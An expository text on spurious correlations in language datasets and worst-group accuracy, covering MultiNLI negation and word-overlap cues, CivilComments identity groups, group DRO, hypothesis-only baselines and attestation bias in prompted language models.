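# Spurious correlations and worst-group robustness in pretrained language models

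## Groups, average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task and fails on other data. Text datasets contain many such correlations. If the toxic comments in a training set mention Muslims more often than the harmless ones do, a model trained to detect toxicity may treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of abuse. A prediction rule learned this way is called a shortcut. It gives the right answer most of the time, and its errors are concentrated in the examples where the correlation does not hold. Those errors barely lower average accuracy, so researchers also measure accuracy separately for each group of examples.

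### Two tasks

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In the MultiNLI (MNLI) dataset, for example, the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way" and the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" are labeled a contradiction. To collect the dataset, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*) showed crowdworkers a sentence from an existing text and asked for three new ones, one definitely true given the original, one that might be true and one definitely false. This produced 392,702 training pairs. For the development and test pairs, four more people each chose a label, and a majority vote decided the final one. Individual annotators agreed with the majority label 88.7% of the time, a useful comparison for models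 that score in the high eighties.

The girlfriend pair also contains a cue, the negation "didn't". In MultiNLI, negation occurs with the contradiction label much more often than with the other two.

Toxicity classification is the task of deciding whether or not a comment is toxic. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) quotes one comment from CivilComments, a set of online news comments labeled for toxicity and for the identities they mention: "As a Christian, I will not be patronizing any of those businesses." The writer announces a boycott but insults nobody. A classifier that labels the comment toxic is probably relying on the word "Christian", or conceivably on "patronizing".

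### Fine-tuning and prompting

A language model is a neural network that predicts words from the words around them, and it learns to do this during pretraining, on large amounts of unlabelled text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained a model of the same name on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, masked most of them and trained the network to recover the originals. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source. Pretraining uses no entailment or toxicity labels.

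To fine-tune the pretrained network, developers add one output layer and continue training all the weights on labelled examples of a single task. For three-way inference with the smaller version of BERT, the new layer adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to the existing 110 million. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the training pairs and reached 84.6% accuracy on MultiNLI with this model, and 86.7% with a larger BERT of 340 million parameters. RoBERTa, the other classifier common in this literature, keeps BERT's basic design, but its developers pretrained it for longer and on more text.

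Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user describes the task in words, perhaps adds a few solved examples, and reads the label from the text the model generates. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, using anything from no solved examples (zero-shot) to as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot).

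Spurious correlations were one reason Brown and colleagues studied GPT-3 without fine-tuning. They argued that a model has more room to exploit such correlations when it is more expressive and its training data is narrower, and fine-tuning trains a very expressive model on very narrow data. A zero-shot model doesn't train on the narrow dataset, so it can't learn that dataset's spurious correlations unless they also occur throughout the pretraining text. The argument is plausible, but Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, so they had no direct comparison to support it.

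Prompted models also have groups on which they perform worse. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, a plain instruction to mark CivilComments comments as toxic or not. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on toxic and on non-toxic comments, was 66.5% for comments that mention white people, the lowest among eight identities. A low score for one identity is a reason to check whether the model uses a shortcut, but it does not prove that it does, since the comments in that group may be harder to classify.

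### From the average loss to the worst group

Each example has a label y and a spurious feature with value a. A group g = (y, a) is the set of examples that share both. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studies negation in MultiNLI by dividing the data into six groups, one for each of the three labels with and without a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the hypothesis. The groups are very unequal in size. Entailment with a negation word accounts for only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, or 0.7%. These pairs are called minority examples, or counterexamples, because the negation word points to the wrong label.

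Training adjusts the model's weights, written θ, to reduce a loss ℓ, a penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on the right label. Ordinary training minimises the mean penalty over all n training examples:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM); "average-loss training" says the same thing more plainly. The loss of one group is the same mean over the n<sub>g</sub> examples of that group only:

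$$R_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

It follows that the average loss is a sum of the group losses, each weighted by the group's share of the data:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, R_g(\theta)$$

Accuracy works the same way. If Acc<sub>g</sub> is the fraction of group g that the model labels correctly, average accuracy is the weighted sum of these fractions, and worst-group accuracy is the smallest of them:

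$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_{g} \text{Acc}_g$$

Group-robust objectives aim at this minimum during training. The best known, group DRO, minimises the largest group loss instead of the mean.

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 new examples. The cue points to the right label in 950 of them, and the model gets 931 of these right (98%). In the other 50, the cue points to the wrong label, and the model gets 15 right (30%). Its average accuracy is therefore 94.6% (946 of 1,000), and its worst-group accuracy is 30%. The table compares this model with two hypothetical ones, one that uses only the cue and one that ignores the cue and is equally accurate in both groups.

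| Classifier | 950 majority examples | 50 minority examples | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 98% | 30% | 94.6% | 30% |
| Cue only | 100% | 0% | 95.0% | 0% |
| No cue | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 90% |

The cue-only classifier has the higher average accuracy, although it has not learned the task at all. A model that does not use the cue must be right more than 95% of the time to beat it, and few models are that good at NLI. The minority examples also have little effect on the average. Raising accuracy on the 50 minority examples from 30% to 90% adds 30 correct answers, and a drop of 3.2 percentage points on the 950 majority examples cancels that gain.

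Training minimizes a loss rather than maximizing accuracy directly. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. With two equally common labels, blind guessing gives an average loss of 0.693. A model that uses only the cue gets its lowest average loss, 0.199, by giving 95% probability to the label the cue points to. Learning this one word removes more than 70% of the loss, probably early in training, because a single word is easy to learn.

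The 50 minority examples account for three quarters of the remaining loss, so they still influence training that minimizes average loss. But a network with 110 million weights can eliminate that loss while still relying on the cue, by fitting each of the 50 examples as a separate exception.

Results on real data are similar. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI for twenty passes, it reached 99.9% accuracy on the worst group of the training set, but on new pairs it scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group. The model had fitted the rare training pairs without learning to handle new pairs like them. The same researchers built Waterbirds, an image dataset with the same 95-to-5 split, by pasting 95% of the waterbirds onto water and 95% of the landbirds onto land. A network trained on it with average loss scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

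Worst-group accuracy matters even when the group is only 5% of the data. One reason is fairness, when the 5% are comments by or about particular people. Another is that the group's share may change. Koh and colleagues call it subpopulation shift when the groups stay the same but their proportions change. If half of the new examples were minority examples, the model with 94.6% average accuracy would score 64%. Accuracy on any mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below worst-group accuracy as long as the kinds of examples within each group stay the same.

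### Reading a worst-group score

A worst-group score depends on how researchers define the groups. On CivilComments, Koh and colleagues cross eight identities with two labels and report the worst accuracy among the 16 groups. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) merges the identities into one yes-or-no feature, which leaves four groups. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), which evaluates a deployed toxicity classifier, reports the worst score among eight identities, pooling toxic and non-toxic comments. For the same predictions, the worst accuracy among the eight identities cannot be lower than the worst among the 16 groups, because each identity's accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on toxic and non-toxic comments. A higher worst-group score may therefore reflect coarser groups rather than a better model.

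LaBonte and colleagues note that the group with the lowest test accuracy is usually, but not always, a minority group. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the group framework to language-model agents and treats the gap in loss between the worst group and the average as a measure of reliance on the spurious feature. This measure is imperfect because a group can also be hard for reasons unrelated to that feature.

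Scores on small groups are also noisy. With 50 examples, an accuracy of 30% has a 95% margin of about 13 percentage points either way, compared with about 1.4 points for the 94.6% average. Taking the minimum adds to the problem because it tends to select a group that scored low by chance. Marchenko and Somov resampled their CivilComments test set thousands of times, with equal numbers of examples in every group, and the identity that had originally scored worst did so again in fewer than half of the resamples. They also split a MultiNLI test set into ten random groups, which differ only by chance. Of 22 prompts, 17 had shown a significant gain on the full test set, but none showed a significant gain when scored on the worst of the ten groups. A difference of two or three points in worst-group accuracy between two models is therefore weak evidence unless the groups are large or the experiment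 is repeated many times.

### Group tests and challenge sets

Two kinds of test show whether a classifier relies on a cue. A group test divides held-out data from the same source as the training data by label and cue, then measures accuracy on each group. All the worst-group figures above come from group tests. A challenge set is a separate dataset that researchers build so that the cue no longer predicts the label. The best-known one for inference is HANS, which contains 30,000 sentence pairs in which word overlap does not predict entailment.

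The group test uses text similar to what the classifier will process in use. However, it needs a label for the spurious feature on every test example, and it leaves the dataset's other regularities in place, so a model may classify a minority example correctly using a second shortcut. A challenge set can isolate one cue and supply thousands of counterexamples where natural data has a few dozen. But its sentences may be unlike the model's training text, in which case a low score partly reflects that unfamiliarity. Accuracy on a challenge set also does not measure the error rate in ordinary use.

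The two kinds of test can also rank the same models differently. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with average-loss training and ran both kinds of test. On HANS, BERT scored about 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and RoBERTa scored about 74%. On the 16 groups of CivilComments, BERT had an average accuracy of 92.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 59.0%, while RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was slightly lower, at 55.7%. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that stronger pretraining defeats the word-overlap shortcut but does not separate identity from toxicity. That may well be right, but their comparison changes the cue, the task and the kind of test together, so it doesn't show which of these makes the difference.

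Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to annotate the comments for religion, race and gender, which costs money and can raise privacy problems. Developers are building larger pretrained models anyway, and in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that these did better on MultiNLI's worst group under plain average-loss training. They recommend using larger pretrained models when group labels are missing, but found that group DRO generally did better when labels were available. LaBonte and colleagues found that larger models helped only when combined with a suitable class-balancing method. These findings raise the question of whether pretraining and scale can replace group-robust objectives.

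## When the label can be read from the hypothesis alone

A classifier given only the hypothesis does much better than guessing on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two best-known crowdsourced datasets for natural language inference, even though the label is supposed to depend on how the hypothesis relates to the premise. This happens because people asked to write a hypothesis for a given label tend to do so in a few recognizable ways.

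### Writing habits

The premises in SNLI (the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, 2015) are captions of Flickr photographs. Crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses for each caption, one per label, as they later did for MultiNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for patterns in these hypotheses in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." In the neutral one, she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family", and in the contradiction she is "not taking money" for them.

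Workers can do the assignment quickly by editing a true sentence. Removing detail leaves it true, adding a purpose produces a sentence that may or may not be true, and adding "not" usually makes it false. Because many workers make the same edits, general wording in the finished dataset is associated with entailment, purpose clauses with neutral, and negation with contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts.

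The crowd workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses left many clues to the label. For entailment, they replaced specific words such as "guitar" with general ones such as "instrument", and for neutral they added adjectives such as "tall" or "sad". "Sleeping" is a sign of contradiction because it conflicts with almost any activity in a photograph. "Cat" is another, probably because many of the photographs show dogs. The instructions may have contributed to these patterns. Their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailment in SNLI. Length is also a clue, since about half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral.

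To rank the words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and a label l occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w, l) = \log \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\,p(l)} = \log \frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a simpler score, p(l | w), which is the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label. In MultiNLI, 79.0% of hypotheses containing "never" are contradictions, according to *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020). About a third of all pairs are contradictions, so the PMI is log(0.79 / 0.33), or roughly 0.87. Both scores are unreliable for rare words, since a word that occurs once has a p(l | w) of 100% for the label it appears with. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every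 count, and Liu and colleagues ignored phrases found in fewer than 50 pairs.

No single word accounts for much of the data. Of the five words most typical of contradiction in MultiNLI, the most frequent occurs in only 7.6% of contradictions. But when Liu and colleagues searched SNLI for phrases of up to three words, allowing gaps between the words, they found that about 96% of the training pairs contain at least one phrase that occurs with a single label more than half the time. About a third contain one that does so more than 80% of the time.

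### Classifiers that never see the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText on the hypotheses alone. FastText is an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Poliak and colleagues also trained on the hypotheses alone, but used a neural network that reads the words in order. The table gives the accuracy of both. "Matched" pairs come from the same kinds of text as the MultiNLI training data, and "mismatched" pairs come from other kinds.

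| Dataset | Always the most common label | fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | Neural network (Poliak and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only network on ten datasets, and it beat always guessing the most common label on six. People wrote the hypotheses only for SNLI and MultiNLI. For the other eight, researchers had paired or edited sentences and asked people to judge them, or had converted data from another task. Cues were usually weaker in these eight, and on four of them the network did no better than guessing the most common label. But on one converted dataset, SPR, which is about the roles that people and things play in an event, it scored 86.6%, against 65.4% for the most common label and 80.6% for the best published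 system that read both sentences. Such cues can therefore come from sources other than crowdworkers' habits.

A hypothesis-only score above chance shows that a dataset's hypotheses contain cues to the label, but not whether a model that reads both sentences uses them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair easy if fastText had labeled it correctly without the premise, and hard otherwise. The best of the three full models they tried scored 87.6% on the easy pairs in MultiNLI's matched test set and 64.1% on the hard ones.

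None of those three was a pretrained language model. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test that included BERT and RoBERTa, but they counted a pair as hard only if every telltale phrase in the hypothesis pointed to a wrong label. Such pairs are minority examples as defined in the previous section. InferSent, a network without language-model pretraining, scored 92.7% on the easy MultiNLI pairs and 54.4% on the hard ones. BERT scored 95.2% and 75.0%, and RoBERTa 96.5% and 81.4%. With ordinary average-loss training, the gap fell from 38 points for InferSent to 20 for BERT and 15 for RoBERTa. Some of the remaining 15 points may not come from shortcuts, because an entailed sentence that contains "no" is probably harder to judge than one that doesn't.

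### The negation groups

Research on worst-group accuracy in MultiNLI focuses on one cue, the four negation words that Sagawa and colleagues used to form their six groups. The table shows these groups with example hypotheses and most of the group sizes from *Mind the GAP* (2024), which uses the same division.

| Label | Negation word | Training pairs | Example hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | yes | 11,158 | "there is no clash about art" |
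| Contradiction | no | 57,498 | "residents are stuck here but they can't go anywhere else" |
| Entailment | yes | 1,521 | "the postal service cost us citizens almost nothing in the late 80's" |
| Entailment | no | 67,376 | "the old man showed amusement" |
| Neutral | yes | 68,622 together with the next row | "it's better than nothing" |
| Neutral | no | | "i like the flavour of the food" |

By these figures, 16% of contradictions contain one of the four words, compared with 2% of entailments. Entailment with negation is the smallest group, but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with negation.

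The division misses "not" and its contractions, so it counts the hypothesis about the stuck residents as having no negation, along with "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" from the previous section. It also covers only a small part of what a classifier can learn from the hypothesis. A rule that answers "contradiction" whenever one of the four words is present and "entailment" otherwise would be right on 38.1% of the training pairs. That is not much better than the 33.4% from always answering "entailment", while the hypothesis-only classifiers reach about 54%. A model could do well on all six groups and still treat "because" as a sign of the neutral label. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI measures robustness to one cue, and training on these groups should reduce reliance on that cue only.

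### Which correlations are spurious?

The choice of negation is also a problem, because "not" changes the meaning of a sentence and a good classifier has to take it into account. It is unclear in what sense negation's correlation with the label is spurious.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue for the broadest position, that *every* correlation between a single word and the label in a language-understanding task is spurious. "Amazing" occurs mostly in positive film reviews, but it can also occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | x<sub>i</sub>) is 0.5 for every word x<sub>i</sub>.

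People rarely produce data like this. Gardner and colleagues model a writer who drafts examples from an unbiased source but, if a draft combines a certain word with label 0, throws it away with probability r. Half of the drafts with the word have label 1, and all of these survive. Of the other half, only a fraction 1 − r survives. The share of label 1 among the surviving examples with the word is therefore

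$$p(y = 1 \mid x_i) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1 - r)/2} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If r is 0.5, two thirds of the examples containing the word have label 1. The number of examples is not in the formula, so collecting more data in the same way does not change the bias. Hiring more writers helps only if their biases differ, and writers who have all read the same instructions probably share some biases.

The model also leads to a statistical test. If a word occurs n times, and a fraction p̂ of these occurrences have a given label, the test statistic is

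$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

where p<sub>0</sub> is the share expected without bias, one third for SNLI. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words and set a strict threshold to allow for so many tests, which works out at a z of about 5. A word that occurs 20 times, 16 of them in contradictions, scores 4.4 and falls short. One that occurs 10,000 times, 36% of them in neutral hypotheses, scores 5.7 and passes, although its PMI is close to zero. The test therefore flags many ordinary words, including "for" and "to" for neutral and "there" for entailment.

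Models also seem to pick up these weak cues. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to an ALBERT model (a smaller relative of BERT) fine-tuned on SNLI. Compared with the 50 lowest-scoring words for each label, the 50 highest-scoring words raised the model's probability for that label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, and the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

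Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that an informative word may be either relevant or irrelevant to the label. In a set of reviews whose writers happen to like pizza, for example, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" would not change the label, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would reverse it. Only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, and it will fail as soon as the reviewers change.

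Eisenstein illustrates the problem of negation with a toy grammar in which every review joins a plain or negated verb ("is", "isn't") to a good or bad adjective. Suppose that 90% of positive reviews and 90% of negative reviews use the plain verb. The verb then gives no information about the label, although switching it in any review would reverse the label. The adjective is highly informative, because 90% of positive reviews contain a good one and only 10% of negative reviews do. For both parts to be uninformative, half of the reviews of each kind would have to use negation, but people don't write "isn't disappointing" as often as "is delicious". Almost every word in naturally written text will therefore correlate with some label, and Eisenstein concludes that deciding which correlations are a threat requires knowledge of the task.

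Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define two quantities that make the distinction more precise. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example would lose its label if someone replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an example without the feature, and with a different label, would gain the label if someone inserted it:

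$$\text{PN} = p\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\ Y = y\big)$$

$$\text{PS} = p\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\ Y \neq y\big)$$

Y(·) stands for the label after the edit. A director's name in a film review has a low PN and a low PS. "Not" has a high PN for contradiction. For example, if a premise describes a sum that grows over time, "The differential will not grow" contradicts it only because of the "not". Its PS is low, since adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis often does not produce a contradiction. Joshi and colleagues call any feature with a PS below 1 spurious to some degree. They concede that this may cover every feature in language, which brings their position close to that of Gardner and colleagues. They differ in practice because they want models to keep using the necessary features, in combination with the rest of the sentence.

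One study tested RoBERTa on MultiNLI with an irrelevant feature, "!!" added to the end of the hypothesis, and a necessary one, the word overlap between the two sentences. The researchers first balanced the labels so that neither feature predicted them, then trained on examples with the feature and tested on examples without it, and the reverse. Accuracy hardly changed for "!!" but changed a lot for overlap. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap entailments, even though overlap no longer predicted the label. In another experiment, the researchers erased each feature from the model's internal representation. Erasing "!!" did little harm, but erasing overlap sharply lowered accuracy on the minority examples, which the method was supposed to improve.

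When a feature is necessary, group-robust training may help by giving more weight to small groups, so that the model trains more on rare combinations, such as an entailed sentence with "nothing" in it. The model will still rely on the feature, as it should. Accuracy may still differ across groups, since they require different skills. Joshi and colleagues expected large language models to do better here because their pretraining data already contains many such constructions.

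Negation in MultiNLI is best seen as partly a legitimate feature and partly an artifact. The meaning of a negation word is relevant to whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise, but the frequency of these words in contradictions results from how crowdworkers wrote those examples. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that the correlation is absent from text produced under more natural conditions. A model that relies on the frequency of negation instead of its meaning has learned a shortcut.

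### Hypotheses written by language models

Developers now often generate training data with language models, but these models have writing habits of their own, which can also reveal the label. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, asked GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B to write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, using nearly the same instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers received. They then fine-tuned BERT to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It reached 72% accuracy on the human-written hypotheses and between 86% and 96% on the model-written ones.

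Hypotheses written by language models contain cues similar to those in human-written ones, but the cues are more repetitive. GPT-4 often wrote contradictions that put someone in a swimming pool. "Swimming" occurs about 16,000 times in the training hypotheses it wrote, 92% of them in contradictions, so the word appears in roughly a third of its contradictions. A simple classifier using the ten most informative words exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the model-written datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. A BERT classifier trained on human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on new human ones, so many of the cues must be the same.

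Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the new hypotheses share few words with the SNLI hypotheses for the same premise and label. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, compared with 92.7% for SNLI, so checking whether the labels were correct would not have revealed the problem. But they studied unfiltered output from a single prompt, and better instructions might produce better data.

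Later evidence suggests that instructions do matter. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 wrote one set of hypotheses following MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and another following instructions to avoid the best-known cues. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI correctly labelled 65.5% of the first set, after human checking, and 41.9% of the second. Negation words appeared in 39% of the contradictions in the first set and in none of those in the second.

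### Current models and missing nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used these items to test whether today's language models still benefit from the cues. They compared eight language models, four with downloadable weights and four hosted, alongside fine-tuned classifiers such as RoBERTa. They gave each language model the two sentences and asked for a one-word answer, without fine-tuning it on MultiNLI for the experiment.

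The main test removes every noun from both sentences. A human reader can often no longer tell how the two are related, but cues such as "never" and "because" remain. To compare systems with different starting points, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate the share of above-chance performance that survives:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here s<sub>clean</sub> is accuracy on the intact text, s<sub>pert</sub> is accuracy after the change, and c is chance accuracy, which is one third for three labels. RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI falls from 87.8% to 72.8% when nouns are removed from the text, so R is (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or 72%.

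Raw accuracy would be misleading for some language models because they tend to favor a single answer when the text is damaged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI items without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this where possible by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest-scoring answer. The correction raised DeepSeek's R on MultiNLI from 22% to 49%.

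ANLI's writers had to come up with hypotheses that fooled strong models, which left less room for simple cues than in MultiNLI. Every system that answered directly, including RoBERTa, kept 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size made almost no difference. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 kept 68% on MultiNLI and 14% on ANLI, while the 32-billion-parameter version, trained on the same data, kept 70% and 19%.

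The evidence suggests that the models were not recognizing MultiNLI items, even without nouns, from having seen them during pretraining. OLMo's pretraining data are public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a closely related version of them. They found 21% of the MultiNLI premises and 72% of those in the first round of ANLI, whereas recognition would predict a larger share for MultiNLI. For the four downloadable models, damaging the items also reduced accuracy at least as much when the premise was known.

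Newly written items are a stronger test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, and volunteers checked the labels. This gave 368 items that none of the models could have seen: 168 in MultiNLI's style, 148 without its cues and 52 pairs taken from successive versions of Wikipedia articles. They also ran a reverse test, which keeps only nouns and verbs. This removes "not", "never" and the other function words that carry many of the cues. The table shows R for all eight models.

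| Model | MultiNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New MultiNLI-style, no nouns | New cue-free, no nouns | New MultiNLI-style, only nouns and verbs | New cue-free, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
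| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | not run | not run |

When nouns are removed, all seven models tested keep more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items than on the cue-free items, but the pattern reverses when function words are removed. This reversal is the most convincing part of the study, because if the MultiNLI-style items were simply easier, the models should have kept more of their performance on them in both cases.

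The differences for individual models are less certain. With about 150 items of each kind, a difference between two values of R has a margin of error of roughly 16 points either way, so the 4-point gap for DeepSeek-V4-Pro could easily be chance. Because the models answered the same items, their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be. Most items had only one human check, and the cue-free hypotheses are longer.

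The results for MultiNLI itself are mixed. For Qwen3.8 and the two OLMo models, removing nouns lowers accuracy less on items that a hypothesis-only classifier can solve than on other items, as the shortcut explanation predicts. Among the hosted models, GPT-4o loses *more* accuracy on those items, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 show no reliable difference under any kind of damage. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis can't explain why the hosted models differ, and because these models' training data are secret, they can't rule out that the models memorized MultiNLI.

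Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. Reasoning may reduce reliance on cues, but this result comes from one model on 400 items per dataset, without the correction for a preferred answer. The lack of evidence on reasoning models is the largest gap, because the strongest current models also reason before they answer.

The findings on scale are mixed. The cues still help models that have not been fine-tuned on MultiNLI. OLMo 3 32B retains 39% of its above-chance performance when it sees only the hypothesis, which comes to about 55% accuracy, the same as classifiers trained for that task. Brown and colleagues had hoped that prompting would keep a model from learning the quirks of a narrow dataset, but here the prompted model still benefited from them. Yet all eight models scored between 93% and 98% on intact cue-free items, so they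 can evidently draw the inference without a cue. Removing nouns shows what a model can do with the cues when it has little else to go on. Measuring how often a model follows a cue that the full text contradicts would require testing its accuracy on intact minority examples.

### Familiar facts

A model can also guess the label from the hypothesis because its training has already led it to treat the hypothesis as true. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, call this attestation bias. They first had LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B classify each hypothesis as true, false or unknown, with no premise. Then they paired each hypothesis with a random premise about the same people or things. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The models were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times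 as likely to label such a pair an entailment when they had classified the hypothesis as true as when they had not. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random pairs were entailments by accident, which is probably too few to explain a doubling.

The bias also had a large effect on ordinary inference items. McKenna and colleagues separated the items on which familiarity favored the right label from those on which it favored the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first set and 10.8 on the second. PaLM, the largest of the three models, scored 79.1 and 31.5. Replacing names with placeholders such as "location X" narrowed the gap for all three, while instructing them to ignore prior knowledge changed little. The gap also varied by dataset, and on the older RTE-1, PaLM's was under 4 points.

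Attestation bias has a different origin from the other shortcuts in this section. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that it comes from pretraining, whereas hypothesis-only bias comes from artifacts in a labeled dataset. LLaMA and PaLM both showed attestation bias with no training beyond pretraining. Better datasets would not remove it, and more pretraining might make it worse by giving the model more facts to recognize.

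Talman and Chatzikyriakidis provide a more recent, indirect test with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions paired with passages of evidence. Without the passages, five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance on the yes-or-no questions, although a simple classifier found no useful cues in the wording of the questions. The models probably knew many of the answers already. Their knowledge was mostly correct here, so the experiment does not show whether they would follow a passage that contradicted it.

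Familiarity is also an awkward way to define groups for group-robust training, because it depends on the model. A text search can find every hypothesis that contains "never", but McKenna and colleagues had to query each model separately to learn which facts were familiar. The groups would have to be redefined for every new model.

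## When word overlap is taken for entailment

Some shortcuts depend on both sentences. In MNLI, if every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually entailment. A model that has learned this rule correctly predicts entailment when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It also predicts entailment when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not entail the hypothesis.

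The rule probably works in MNLI because many crowdworkers wrote entailed hypotheses by removing detail from the premise, which leaves only words from the premise. For example, one worker shortened "Finally she turned back to him" to "She turned to him". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,419 training pairs with complete overlap, of which 2,158 (89%) are labeled entailment, compared with about a third of all training pairs.

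The remaining 261 pairs, 0.07% of the training set, are the minority examples. There are far fewer of them than the 1,521 entailments with a negation word, and many are weak evidence against the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can fit these pairs by learning that a missing "not" means contradiction, and keep the overlap rule for everything else. Only a few pairs clearly require attention to word order, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", which does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

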